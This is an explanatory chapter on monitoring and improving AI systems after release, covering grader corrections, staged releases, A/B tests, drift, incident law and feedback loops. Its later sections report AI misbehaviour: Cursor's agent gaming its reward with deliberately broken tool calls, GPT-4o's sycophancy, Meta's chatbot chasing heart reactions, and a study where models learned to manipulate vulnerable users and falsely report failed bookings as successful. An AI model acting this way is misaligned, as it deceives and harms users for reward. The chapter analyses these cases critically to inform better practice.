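The share of outputs that an automated grader flags is not the failure rate, but a developer can estimate one from the other, just as a detector's alarms gave an estimate of a disease's prevalence. If q is the share of outputs flagged and p is the true failure rate, the general formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

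p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.2% of outputs, the estimated failure rate is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.79, or about 0.25%. Among 100,000 outputs, the grader flags 1,200, of which only about 200 are real failures, and misses about 50 other failures.

A small error in the specificity has a large effect on the correction. The estimated failure rate is zero if the true specificity is 98.8%, and 0.5% if it is 99.2%. To measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to check about 9,500 good outputs.

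Checking a random sample of the flags takes less work. If reviewers examine 200 flagged outputs and find 34 real failures, or 17%, the failure rate is 0.17 × 1.2% / 0.80, again about 0.25%, with a sampling margin of about 0.08 points. This method doesn't require the grader's specificity, but it does require its sensitivity, 0.80 here. Sensitivity is hard to measure because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain, on average, only half a missed failure. Developers can test the grader on known failures instead, but these may be easier to recognise than the failures nobody has found.

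A specificity of 99% is far too low for rarer failures. OpenAI's grader flagged about 16 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as helping with violent wrongdoing, but a grader with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 1,000. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions is similarly uncertain. The true share could be close to zero if nearly all the labels were false alarms, or 1.6% if Claude missed half of the irreversible actions and raised no false alarms.

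Comparing two versions with the same grader removes much of this error because the false alarms largely cancel out, but only if the grader's specificity is the same for both. A new version that writes in a different style may trigger more false alarms without failing more often.

### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, a new version of a system receives copies of live inputs, and the developer records its outputs without showing them to anyone. Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's sepsis model this way. The inputs are current, unlike the older conversations used for OpenAI's forecasts.

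A shadow run does not show whether a nurse would have acted on an alert, because nobody reacts to a hidden output. As in deployment simulation, the user's next message responds to the old version, and an agent needs simulated tools. The developer also has to pay for twice the computing and handle another copy of people's data. In a hospital, the hidden system may correctly detect an illness that the staff have missed, and they would not see its output.

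In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and extends it to others if no serious problem appears. If no failures occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule assumes that failures are independent and occur at rate p, so the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and it is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

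Suppose a service with 100,000 daily users gives the new version to 1% of them. If none of those 1,000 users has a failure on the first day, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 users a day after the full release. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 trials without a failure. Penda's review of 100 cases from its first AI tool found no harmful advice. By the same rule, if those cases were a random sample, harmful advice could still have occurred in up to 3% of uses.

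The bound assumes that somebody notices every failure. If monitoring detects only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 0.375% for 1,000 trials. It also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 trials come from 100 people who each make much the same request ten times, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which would put the bound closer to 3%.

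Early users are often volunteers, who may be more skilled and patient than later ones. A small release also misses failures that depend on scale. Penda's tool slowed when many clinicians used it at once, and Waymo's backlog formed because hundreds of cars needed confirmation at the same time. Early users bear most of the risk, and they may not know it unless they volunteered.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns live users to two versions of a system and compares outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance comes from the version. The developer should decide in advance which outcome to measure and how many users to include, and keep each person on the same version throughout.

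Small improvements require large tests. To detect a change of δ from a success rate of p, the number of users needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, the accepted chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real change of size δ. For a rise from 60% to 61%, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.24 / 0.0001, or about 38,000 users in each group. Detecting a five-point rise takes only about 1,500 per group, because n is inversely proportional to the square of the change.

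A trial of a popular chatbot can enroll 76,000 users in hours, but a group of clinics may never have that many patients. Clinics usually have to assign clinicians rather than patients, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per clinician and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number of patients grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, which raises 38,000 to about 74,000.

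Developers who repeatedly check the results of a randomised test comparing two versions, and stop at the first significant difference, will find too many differences that aren't real. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. If the outcome is a rating, different kinds of users may respond to each version, so assigning users at random does not remove rating bias.

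An A/B test includes only people who still use the product, and it usually ends before slow effects such as loss of skill can appear. Its result can also be wrong when the groups affect each other. If half of Waymo's cars needed fewer confirmations, the queue would be shorter for the other half too, and the comparison would understate the benefit. Until the test ends, half of the users have the worse version, often without having agreed to take part, which matters much more for medical advice than for page layout.

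### Drift and missing outcomes

A system can become less accurate after it has passed all of these tests. Drift monitoring compares recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period. One common measure, which comes from credit scoring, is the population stability index. The developer sorts the data into categories, and if bᵢ is the share in category i during the reference period and aᵢ is the share now, the index is:

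PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

In the earlier example, the mix of requests changed from 80% easy and 20% hard to 40% easy and 60% hard. The index is then 0.28 + 0.44 = 0.72. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change.

The index uses no labels, so a large value shows that the data have changed but not whether the system has become less accurate.

To find that out, the developer needs the true outcomes. Rao and colleagues cite research that found these are often delayed, costly or unavailable. If outcomes take 90 days to arrive, a system that handles 1,000 cases a day and deteriorates today will handle 90,000 more cases before the first evidence appears.

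The system's own decisions prevent other outcomes from being observed. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. If a screening system misses a disease, the patient has no particular reason to see the specialist who would notice it. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm.

Having people review a random sample of cases immediately avoids much of the delay, provided the sample includes cases in which the system took no action. Brant and colleagues sampled eye screenings in India from patients with and without a referral, so they could count the cases the system had missed. Such reviews take experts' time and require them to open the records of people who may be healthy.

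### Field trials and NIST's ARIA programme

In a field trial, researchers study people using a system in its normal setting or a similar one, and collect more information than routine monitoring provides. Penda's trial in Nairobi is one example. NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) applies part of this approach to many systems at once.

*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing sends a fixed list of prompts to an application. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people receive brief instructions, use the application as they normally would, and then answer a questionnaire. Trained annotators judge the conversations from all three levels by the same criteria.

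*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 pilot covered seven applications from five organisations. Users asked about a television series without wanting to learn the ending, planned a meal around their dietary needs, or planned a trip. These are proxy tasks; a television spoiler, for instance, stands in for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

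NIST's pilot report (2025) gives example scores from 0 to 10 for three applications, with higher scores meaning more risk. Because the applications did different tasks, only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

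Field testing found more risk than the fixed prompts did for A and B, but less than half as much for C. The fixed prompts may explain the result for C. Seven of the eight were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one of those asked for the meat to be as raw as possible. Field testers chose their own meals, and few people would ask for meat that raw.

The testers and annotators also disagreed in field testing. The testers' answers produced lower risk scores than the annotators' judgments for applications A and C, and a higher score for B. In the initial, uncalibrated annotations, the annotators answered "unable to determine" about 15% of the time when asked whether an application had broken its rules. NIST is still developing ways to express the uncertainty of the scores, so these three examples are more useful as illustrations of the method than as measurements of the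 applications.

ARIA's field testing falls between testing with simulated users and deployment. The testers are real people who write their own messages, but NIST recruits them and sets the tasks, and a bad travel plan has no real consequences for them. Schwartz and colleagues say that the programme simulates real-world conditions, and they leave it to each round of testing to establish whether the proxy tasks are valid. The advantages are that NIST can repeat a test with different applications and that rules for research on human subjects cover the participants. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for evaluations in the style of ARIA.

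One participant in the NIST workshops said that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from human-subjects rules. By then, the developer may have replaced the model.

### Interviews and observation

Visits to a workplace can reveal causes that don't appear in any log, such as the dim screening rooms in Thailand. Such visits are better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. If a problem affects 30% of clinics, researchers who visit 11 randomly chosen clinics, the number in the Thai fieldwork, have a 98% chance of encountering it. If it affects 5% of clinics, the chance is only 43%.

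Interviews can also reveal use that the developer has no record of. Workshop participants told NIST that organisations often do not know which AI systems their staff use, especially on personal devices. An employee may admit to such use if a researcher promises confidentiality. But others may be unwilling to criticise a tool their manager chose, and people may work more carefully while someone watches. Visits take up staff time and can expose patients or customers to an observer.

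Rao and colleagues found that comments about how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature. They suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

### Incident reports and the law

An incident report describes a case in which a system caused harm or nearly did. These reports can reveal serious failures that are too rare to appear in any sample. Several public databases collect them, including one from the OECD and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Rao and colleagues, the databases use different criteria, there is no central body to report to, and the reports depend heavily on news coverage. Companies have little incentive to report their own failures.

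The number of reports is a poor measure of risk unless it is compared with the amount of use. If a system has 40 reported incidents with 1 million users one year and 60 with 2 million users the next, the rate has fallen from 40 to 30 per million users. More publicity could also have increased the number of reports. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people, such as slightly worse advice, may never be reported because no individual can detect it. Even without a name, a detailed report can identify the person harmed through the time and circumstances it describes.

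The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this monitoring. Article 72, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The data may come from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or other sources. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring.

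Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities, meaning those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

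Good monitoring helps establish the required likely link, since a provider with poor records may not recognise that its system contributed to a death. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to monitor the system, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and inform the provider of serious incidents.

Companies have more time to prepare than the Act originally allowed. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the high-risk obligations for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, listed in Annex I, the obligations begin in August 2028. The Omnibus also revised the requirements for post-market monitoring (Future of Privacy Forum,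 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from most of the postponed obligations, but they concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect until the new dates.

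## Training on user feedback, and the loops it creates

Developers can use records of live use to train a system as well as to monitor it. If programmers keep rejecting one kind of suggestion, for instance, an automatic procedure can train the model to produce fewer of that kind. The same programmers then use the new version, and their reactions become the next batch of training data. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data its developer later uses to judge or train it.

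Most chatbots learn what people prefer from paid annotators, who compare answers by following written guidelines. Users' reactions are cheaper to collect, and they come from the people the system is for. For the makers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, training on live use also removes the need to simulate programmers and their computers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the programmers are much harder to simulate.

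### From a logged reaction to an updated model

Training on live feedback usually takes these steps:

1. The product logs what the model received, what it produced and how the user reacted.
2. The developer converts each reaction into a reward.
3. If few users react, the developer may train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the reaction, so that every output can have a score.
4. A training procedure adjusts the main model to make outputs with high rewards more likely.
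5. The developer tests the new version and releases it, and the logging starts again.

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor can compute rewards directly from what users accept and reject. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

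0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. To set a different threshold c, the developer would use a reward of 1 − c for accepted suggestions and −c for rejected ones. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion, among other things.

The training procedure uses a result called the policy gradient theorem. Let s be the situation (the state of the user's code), a the model's action, R(s, a) the reward, and π(a | s, θ) the probability that a model with parameters θ takes that action. The direction in which to change θ to raise the average reward J is:

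∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

For each logged suggestion, the procedure finds the change in the model's parameters that would make the suggestion more likely and multiplies that change by the reward. This makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The procedure averages these changes over suggestions from the current model, so Cursor needs fresh data after every update. In September 2025, the company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next.

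Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The gain is mostly fewer distractions, and the figures don't measure the quality of the accepted code.

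A high acceptance rate can be a poor target. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it optimised the original version of its Copilot coding tool for acceptance, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep, which gives more credit to long suggestions that survive later editing.

### Reward hacking in Cursor's coding agent

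Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the developer wanted. Cursor encountered it when training its coding agent, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that the company could release an improved Composer as often as every five hours. Before each release, Cursor tests the new version for serious losses of performance.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error.

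Cursor at first discarded every training example in which Composer called a software tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call counts as 0. Training would therefore favour a broken call whenever the chance of success was below 50%. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but Cursor wants Tab to do nothing when it is unsure. Cursor corrected Composer's reward by counting broken calls as failures.

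The other fault was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring them past that point, and the share of responses with an edit fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward. (Reward Reports, a proposed form of documentation, would record changes of this kind.)

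Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulator, since real users are trying to get work done and will react badly. If the reward captures what users want, they write, raising it must improve the model. But the reward doesn't always capture this. The broken tool calls went unpunished because users' reactions to them never reached the training data. Some outcomes also arrive too late for such fast updates. If a security flaw takes 30 days to come to light, Cursor could have released more than 140 new versions by then.

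### Meta's training on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from its AI chatbot as feedback. Users attach one to about 0.1% of replies, much less often than programmers accept or reject code, so Meta needed a reward model.

They preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more closely related to whether new users stayed. A 10-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings. This is only a correlation, and people who liked the chatbot from the start may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

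The reward model learned from a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Hearts were so rare that the researchers raised their share of the training data to 10%. As a result, the model's scores are much too high as probabilities, which is an example of label shift. A score of 50% corresponds to about a 0.9% chance of a heart in live use, according to the usual correction. The inflated scores don't matter if the developer only needs to know which of two replies is more likely to get a heart.

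The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt it wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, and Meta tested each on at least a million live prompts. These are Meta's own results:

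| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 with one version and 1,280 with the other. The smaller increase is uncertain. Meta calculated its p-value of 0.034 as if every prompt were independent, but it had randomly assigned users, not prompts, to versions. If each user sent five prompts and the correlation between one user's reactions was only 0.05, the increase would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

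Training can reward a sign of satisfaction as if it were the cause, as happened with farewells. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training made farewells more common, and the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

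The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Han and colleagues say their work raised heart reactions by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is hard to reconcile with their results, because the version that achieved the 28% scored 16% lower on helpfulness. Their preference for the moderate version is easier to defend.

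Across ten earlier chatbot models, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live heart reactions. Meta had not trained those ten models directly on hearts, so, as with a simulator, the developer would need to check the score's accuracy again after training on it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

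The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while two new signals each score the candid reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If only one new signal is added, with a weight of 20% to the main reward's 80%, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If both are added at 20% each, leaving the main reward at 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each new signal separately would therefore not reveal the problem.

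Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

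The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that a version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was sycophantic, but managers approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. The experts' warning is more specific in this account than in OpenAI's.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

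The company then announced changes to its process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Spot checks by experts carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI announces small updates too, and explains their known limitations.

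It also promised better offline tests and A/B tests, and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses.

The A/B tests were weak evidence because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on thumbs-up ratings produces more flattery, and an A/B test that counts those ratings shows an improvement. The testers mattered because their judgment did not depend on the ratings, though this is easier to see in hindsight. If a company held back every update that seemed slightly off to some tester, it would probably hold back many good ones, so a dedicated test for sycophancy is a better remedy than letting testers veto updates over vague doubts.

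The problem predated the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder notes that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. This count doesn't show whether the April update caused any of these crises, or how many would have happened without ChatGPT.

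With GPT-5, OpenAI reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*. Many users missed the friendlier model, so their stated preferences still favored the kind of behavior that had caused the problem. The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone in October 2025.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

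Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a more extreme version of the same risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, they gave positive or negative ratings, and training made the well-rated behaviour more likely.

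The conversations covered four situations. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave better ratings when it supported them. In another, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed and the users could not see the error. The other two involved advice about a risky action and questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

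In these experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and treated nearly everyone else properly.

Even if only a small minority of users are gameable, a model can get more reward by treating them differently. Suppose a harmful reply gets a reward of 1 from a gameable user and 0 from anyone else, and a proper reply gets the reverse. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that always replies properly averages 0.98, and one that always replies harmfully averages 0.02. A model that can tell the users apart averages 1.00 by replying harmfully only to the gameable ones, so training continues to push it towards doing that.

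Ordinary benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the change. The trained models often scored about the same as before training, probably because the test questions contained none of the cues that identified a gameable user. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with a gameable user. A better test would compare the model's replies to the same request from users with different traits, as the researchers did for some examples.

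The attempted remedies also had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved benchmark scores. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

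Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent users in general. Testing the therapy conversations on real people would have been unethical. The background text described gameable users as gullible or dependent, but the effect remained when the researchers removed such descriptions. They found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

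Later deployments support part of the finding. The GPT-4o update showed that feedback from real users can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product, and Meta's model learned to exploit a pattern in real users' reactions. Neither OpenAI nor Meta reported testing whether their models treated vulnerable users differently, so the evidence for the most worrying result still comes from simulation. OpenAI did find that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could supply the kind of personal cues that the simulated chatbot used to choose its targets.

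### Performative prediction

The theory of such loops predates chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank's next model learns from data that its previous model helped create.

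Perdomo and colleagues describe this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) would be the same for every θ.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. For any two models θ and θ′:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · |θ − θ′|

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If raising θ by 1 shifts every outcome by 0.25, ε is 0.25.

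Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or error, of model θ on a data point z. Two models are of special interest:

- A stable point is a model that has the lowest average loss on the data it produces itself. Retraining on that data returns the same model.
- The optimum is the model with the lowest average loss when each candidate is judged on its own data, D(θ). This quantity is the performative risk.

Finding a stable point requires only repeated retraining. The main theorem gives a condition under which this works. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in θ at a rate of at least γ, like a bowl. It also assumes that the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β when θ or z changes. If two models are a certain distance apart, retraining each on its own data multiplies that distance by at most εβ/γ. When

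ε < γ/β

this factor is below 1, so retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. If ε is larger, or the loss lacks either property, retraining can fail to converge.

### A loop that settles on the wrong answer

Suppose a music service chooses θ, the number of jazz tracks it plays to each user per week. Users value each track at z points, which the service measures with a survey, but the tracks crowd out other music at a cost of θ²/2. The loss is the cost minus the value:

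ℓ(z; θ) = θ²/2 − θz

The more jazz people hear, the more they like it, so the average value of a track is 10 + 0.25θ. For this loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so the condition holds.

The service treats the latest survey as fixed, so it minimizes the loss by setting θ to the average z. It starts with no jazz, measures an average of 10, and sets θ to 10. The next survey gives an average of 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 12.5, and the one after that gives about 13.1. The distance to the stable point shrinks by a factor of four each time, and θ settles at 10/0.75, or about 13.3.

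To find the optimum, substitute the average value into the loss before minimising:

θ²/2 − θ(10 + 0.25θ) = 0.25θ² − 10θ

The loss is lowest at θ = 20, where it is −100, compared with −88.9 at the stable point. Retraining misses the optimum because it ignores how playing more jazz changes what each track is worth. The service could retrain for years without noticing a problem, since every new survey would confirm its existing model.

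Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point and an optimum are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with z. In this example, L is the largest permitted θ. If that is 20 tracks, the bound is 10 and the actual distance is 6.7. If it is 100 tracks, the bound is 50, which is too loose to be much help.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) uses a loss of the same form to show that the result can be much worse. When ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining still converges, but in the paper's example it converges to the model with the highest performative risk. If ε were 0.6 in the music example, the service would settle at 25 tracks, although playing more would keep lowering the loss.

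Their remedy is to estimate the distribution map and then choose the best model for it. The music service could play no jazz to one group and 10 jazz tracks a week to another. If the average values were 10 and 12.5, it could calculate from the difference that the best θ is 20. This assumes the relationship is linear. The trial would also have to last long enough for tastes to change.

### Loops in routing and policing

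Traffic prediction can produce a loop that never settles. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two equal roads, and the journey takes 20 minutes plus 1 minute for every 50 cars on the road. An app predicts today's times from yesterday's and sends everyone to the road that was faster. That road then takes 40 minutes while the other is empty, so the next day the app sends everyone to the other road. If the drivers split equally, each journey would take 30 minutes.

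The theorem does not apply because a tiny change in the prediction can move all 1,000 drivers, so no finite ε limits the effect. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same alternation. The app could avoid the alternation by accounting for how its predictions affect drivers and dividing them between the roads.

Crime predictions can be stable even when they are wrong. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police record offences in proportion to their patrols. If 60% of patrols go to the first district, so do 60% of recorded offences, and a model trained on the records recommends sending 60% there again. Every division of patrols is a stable point, and nobody could tell from the records that an equal division would match the true crime rates. For a model that fits the recorded share by least squares, ε and γ/β are both 1, so the guarantee of a single stable point narrowly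 fails.

Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues point out. The district with more patrols could then look safer than it would be without them, and a new model might lead the police to move officers away. The two effects work in opposite directions and cannot be separated using arrest records alone. A survey of victims would help because it does not depend on where the police were.

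### Where the theory does not fit language models

The main theorem requires a strongly convex loss, but the loss of a large neural network is not convex in its parameters, so there is no positive γ and the condition ε < γ/β does not apply. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this problem by making the data distribution depend on a network's predictions rather than its parameters. This is more realistic, because two networks with different parameters but identical outputs produce the same data. The results are for classifiers, however, and do not establish that a chatbot trained on ratings will converge.

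The sensitivity, ε, is also unknown. The companies' accounts contain no estimate of it, and a small change in parameters could alter a chatbot's tone in every conversation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps between versions and another that protects underrepresented groups. These methods may make a loop steadier or fairer, but it can still settle at a poor stable point.

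The main theorem also assumes unlimited data and complete retraining at each round, whereas Cursor takes small steps from limited data. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence for small steps too, but under a stricter condition. With β = γ = 1, ε must be below about 0.5 even for very small steps. Their guarantee for limited data requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of values describing each one. Conversations have far too many values for this guarantee to be useful.

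The theory also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever a developer deploys it. But people's use of chatbots also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Identical replies could therefore have received different ratings in 2024 and 2025.

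Reaching the optimum benefits users only to the extent that the loss reflects their interests. In the music example, reaching it means deliberately changing people's tastes, which some users might welcome. If a chatbot's loss came from thumbs-up ratings, the optimum could involve making people more dependent or easier to please. The policy gradient formula limits this somewhat, because it rewards a reply for the reaction that follows but treats the mix of future situations as fixed. A method that also rewarded replies for long-term changes in users would come closer to the optimum, and it could do users more harm if the ratings were a poor measure of their interests.

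## Deciding what to change after release

Cursor's training procedure automatically turns users' reactions into a new model. But most changes to a deployed system depend on people, who have to notice a problem, work out which part of the system caused it, and decide whether a fix is worth the risk of breaking something else.

### From a failure to a permanent test

A team can handle each failure in eight steps:

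1. Find the failure through a complaint, a log, a visit or an offline test, and save everything needed to reproduce it.
2. Estimate how often it happens and how much harm it does each time.
3. Locate the cause by replaying the saved case with one part of the system changed at a time.
4. Choose a change, and write down what it should improve, by how much, and what it might make worse.
5. Test the change offline on the failure itself, on ordinary cases and on earlier failures.
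6. Release it to a small share of users first, with a limit at which the team will reverse it.
7. Compare the outcome with the written prediction.
8. Add the failure to the tests that every later version must pass.

The second step is difficult when a team must weigh a common nuisance against a rare but severe failure. Suppose a bank's agent handles a million conversations a month. It passes the customer to a human for no good reason in 5% of them, which wastes ten minutes for each of 50,000 people, or about 8,300 hours in all. It posts a replacement card to an old address in 0.01%, which affects 100 people, some of whom may lose money to a thief. The team could convert both harms to money and fix the more expensive one first, but the answer would depend on a rate that nobody can measure well. It is safer to set a maximum rate for severe failures and rank only the ordinary ones by total cost.

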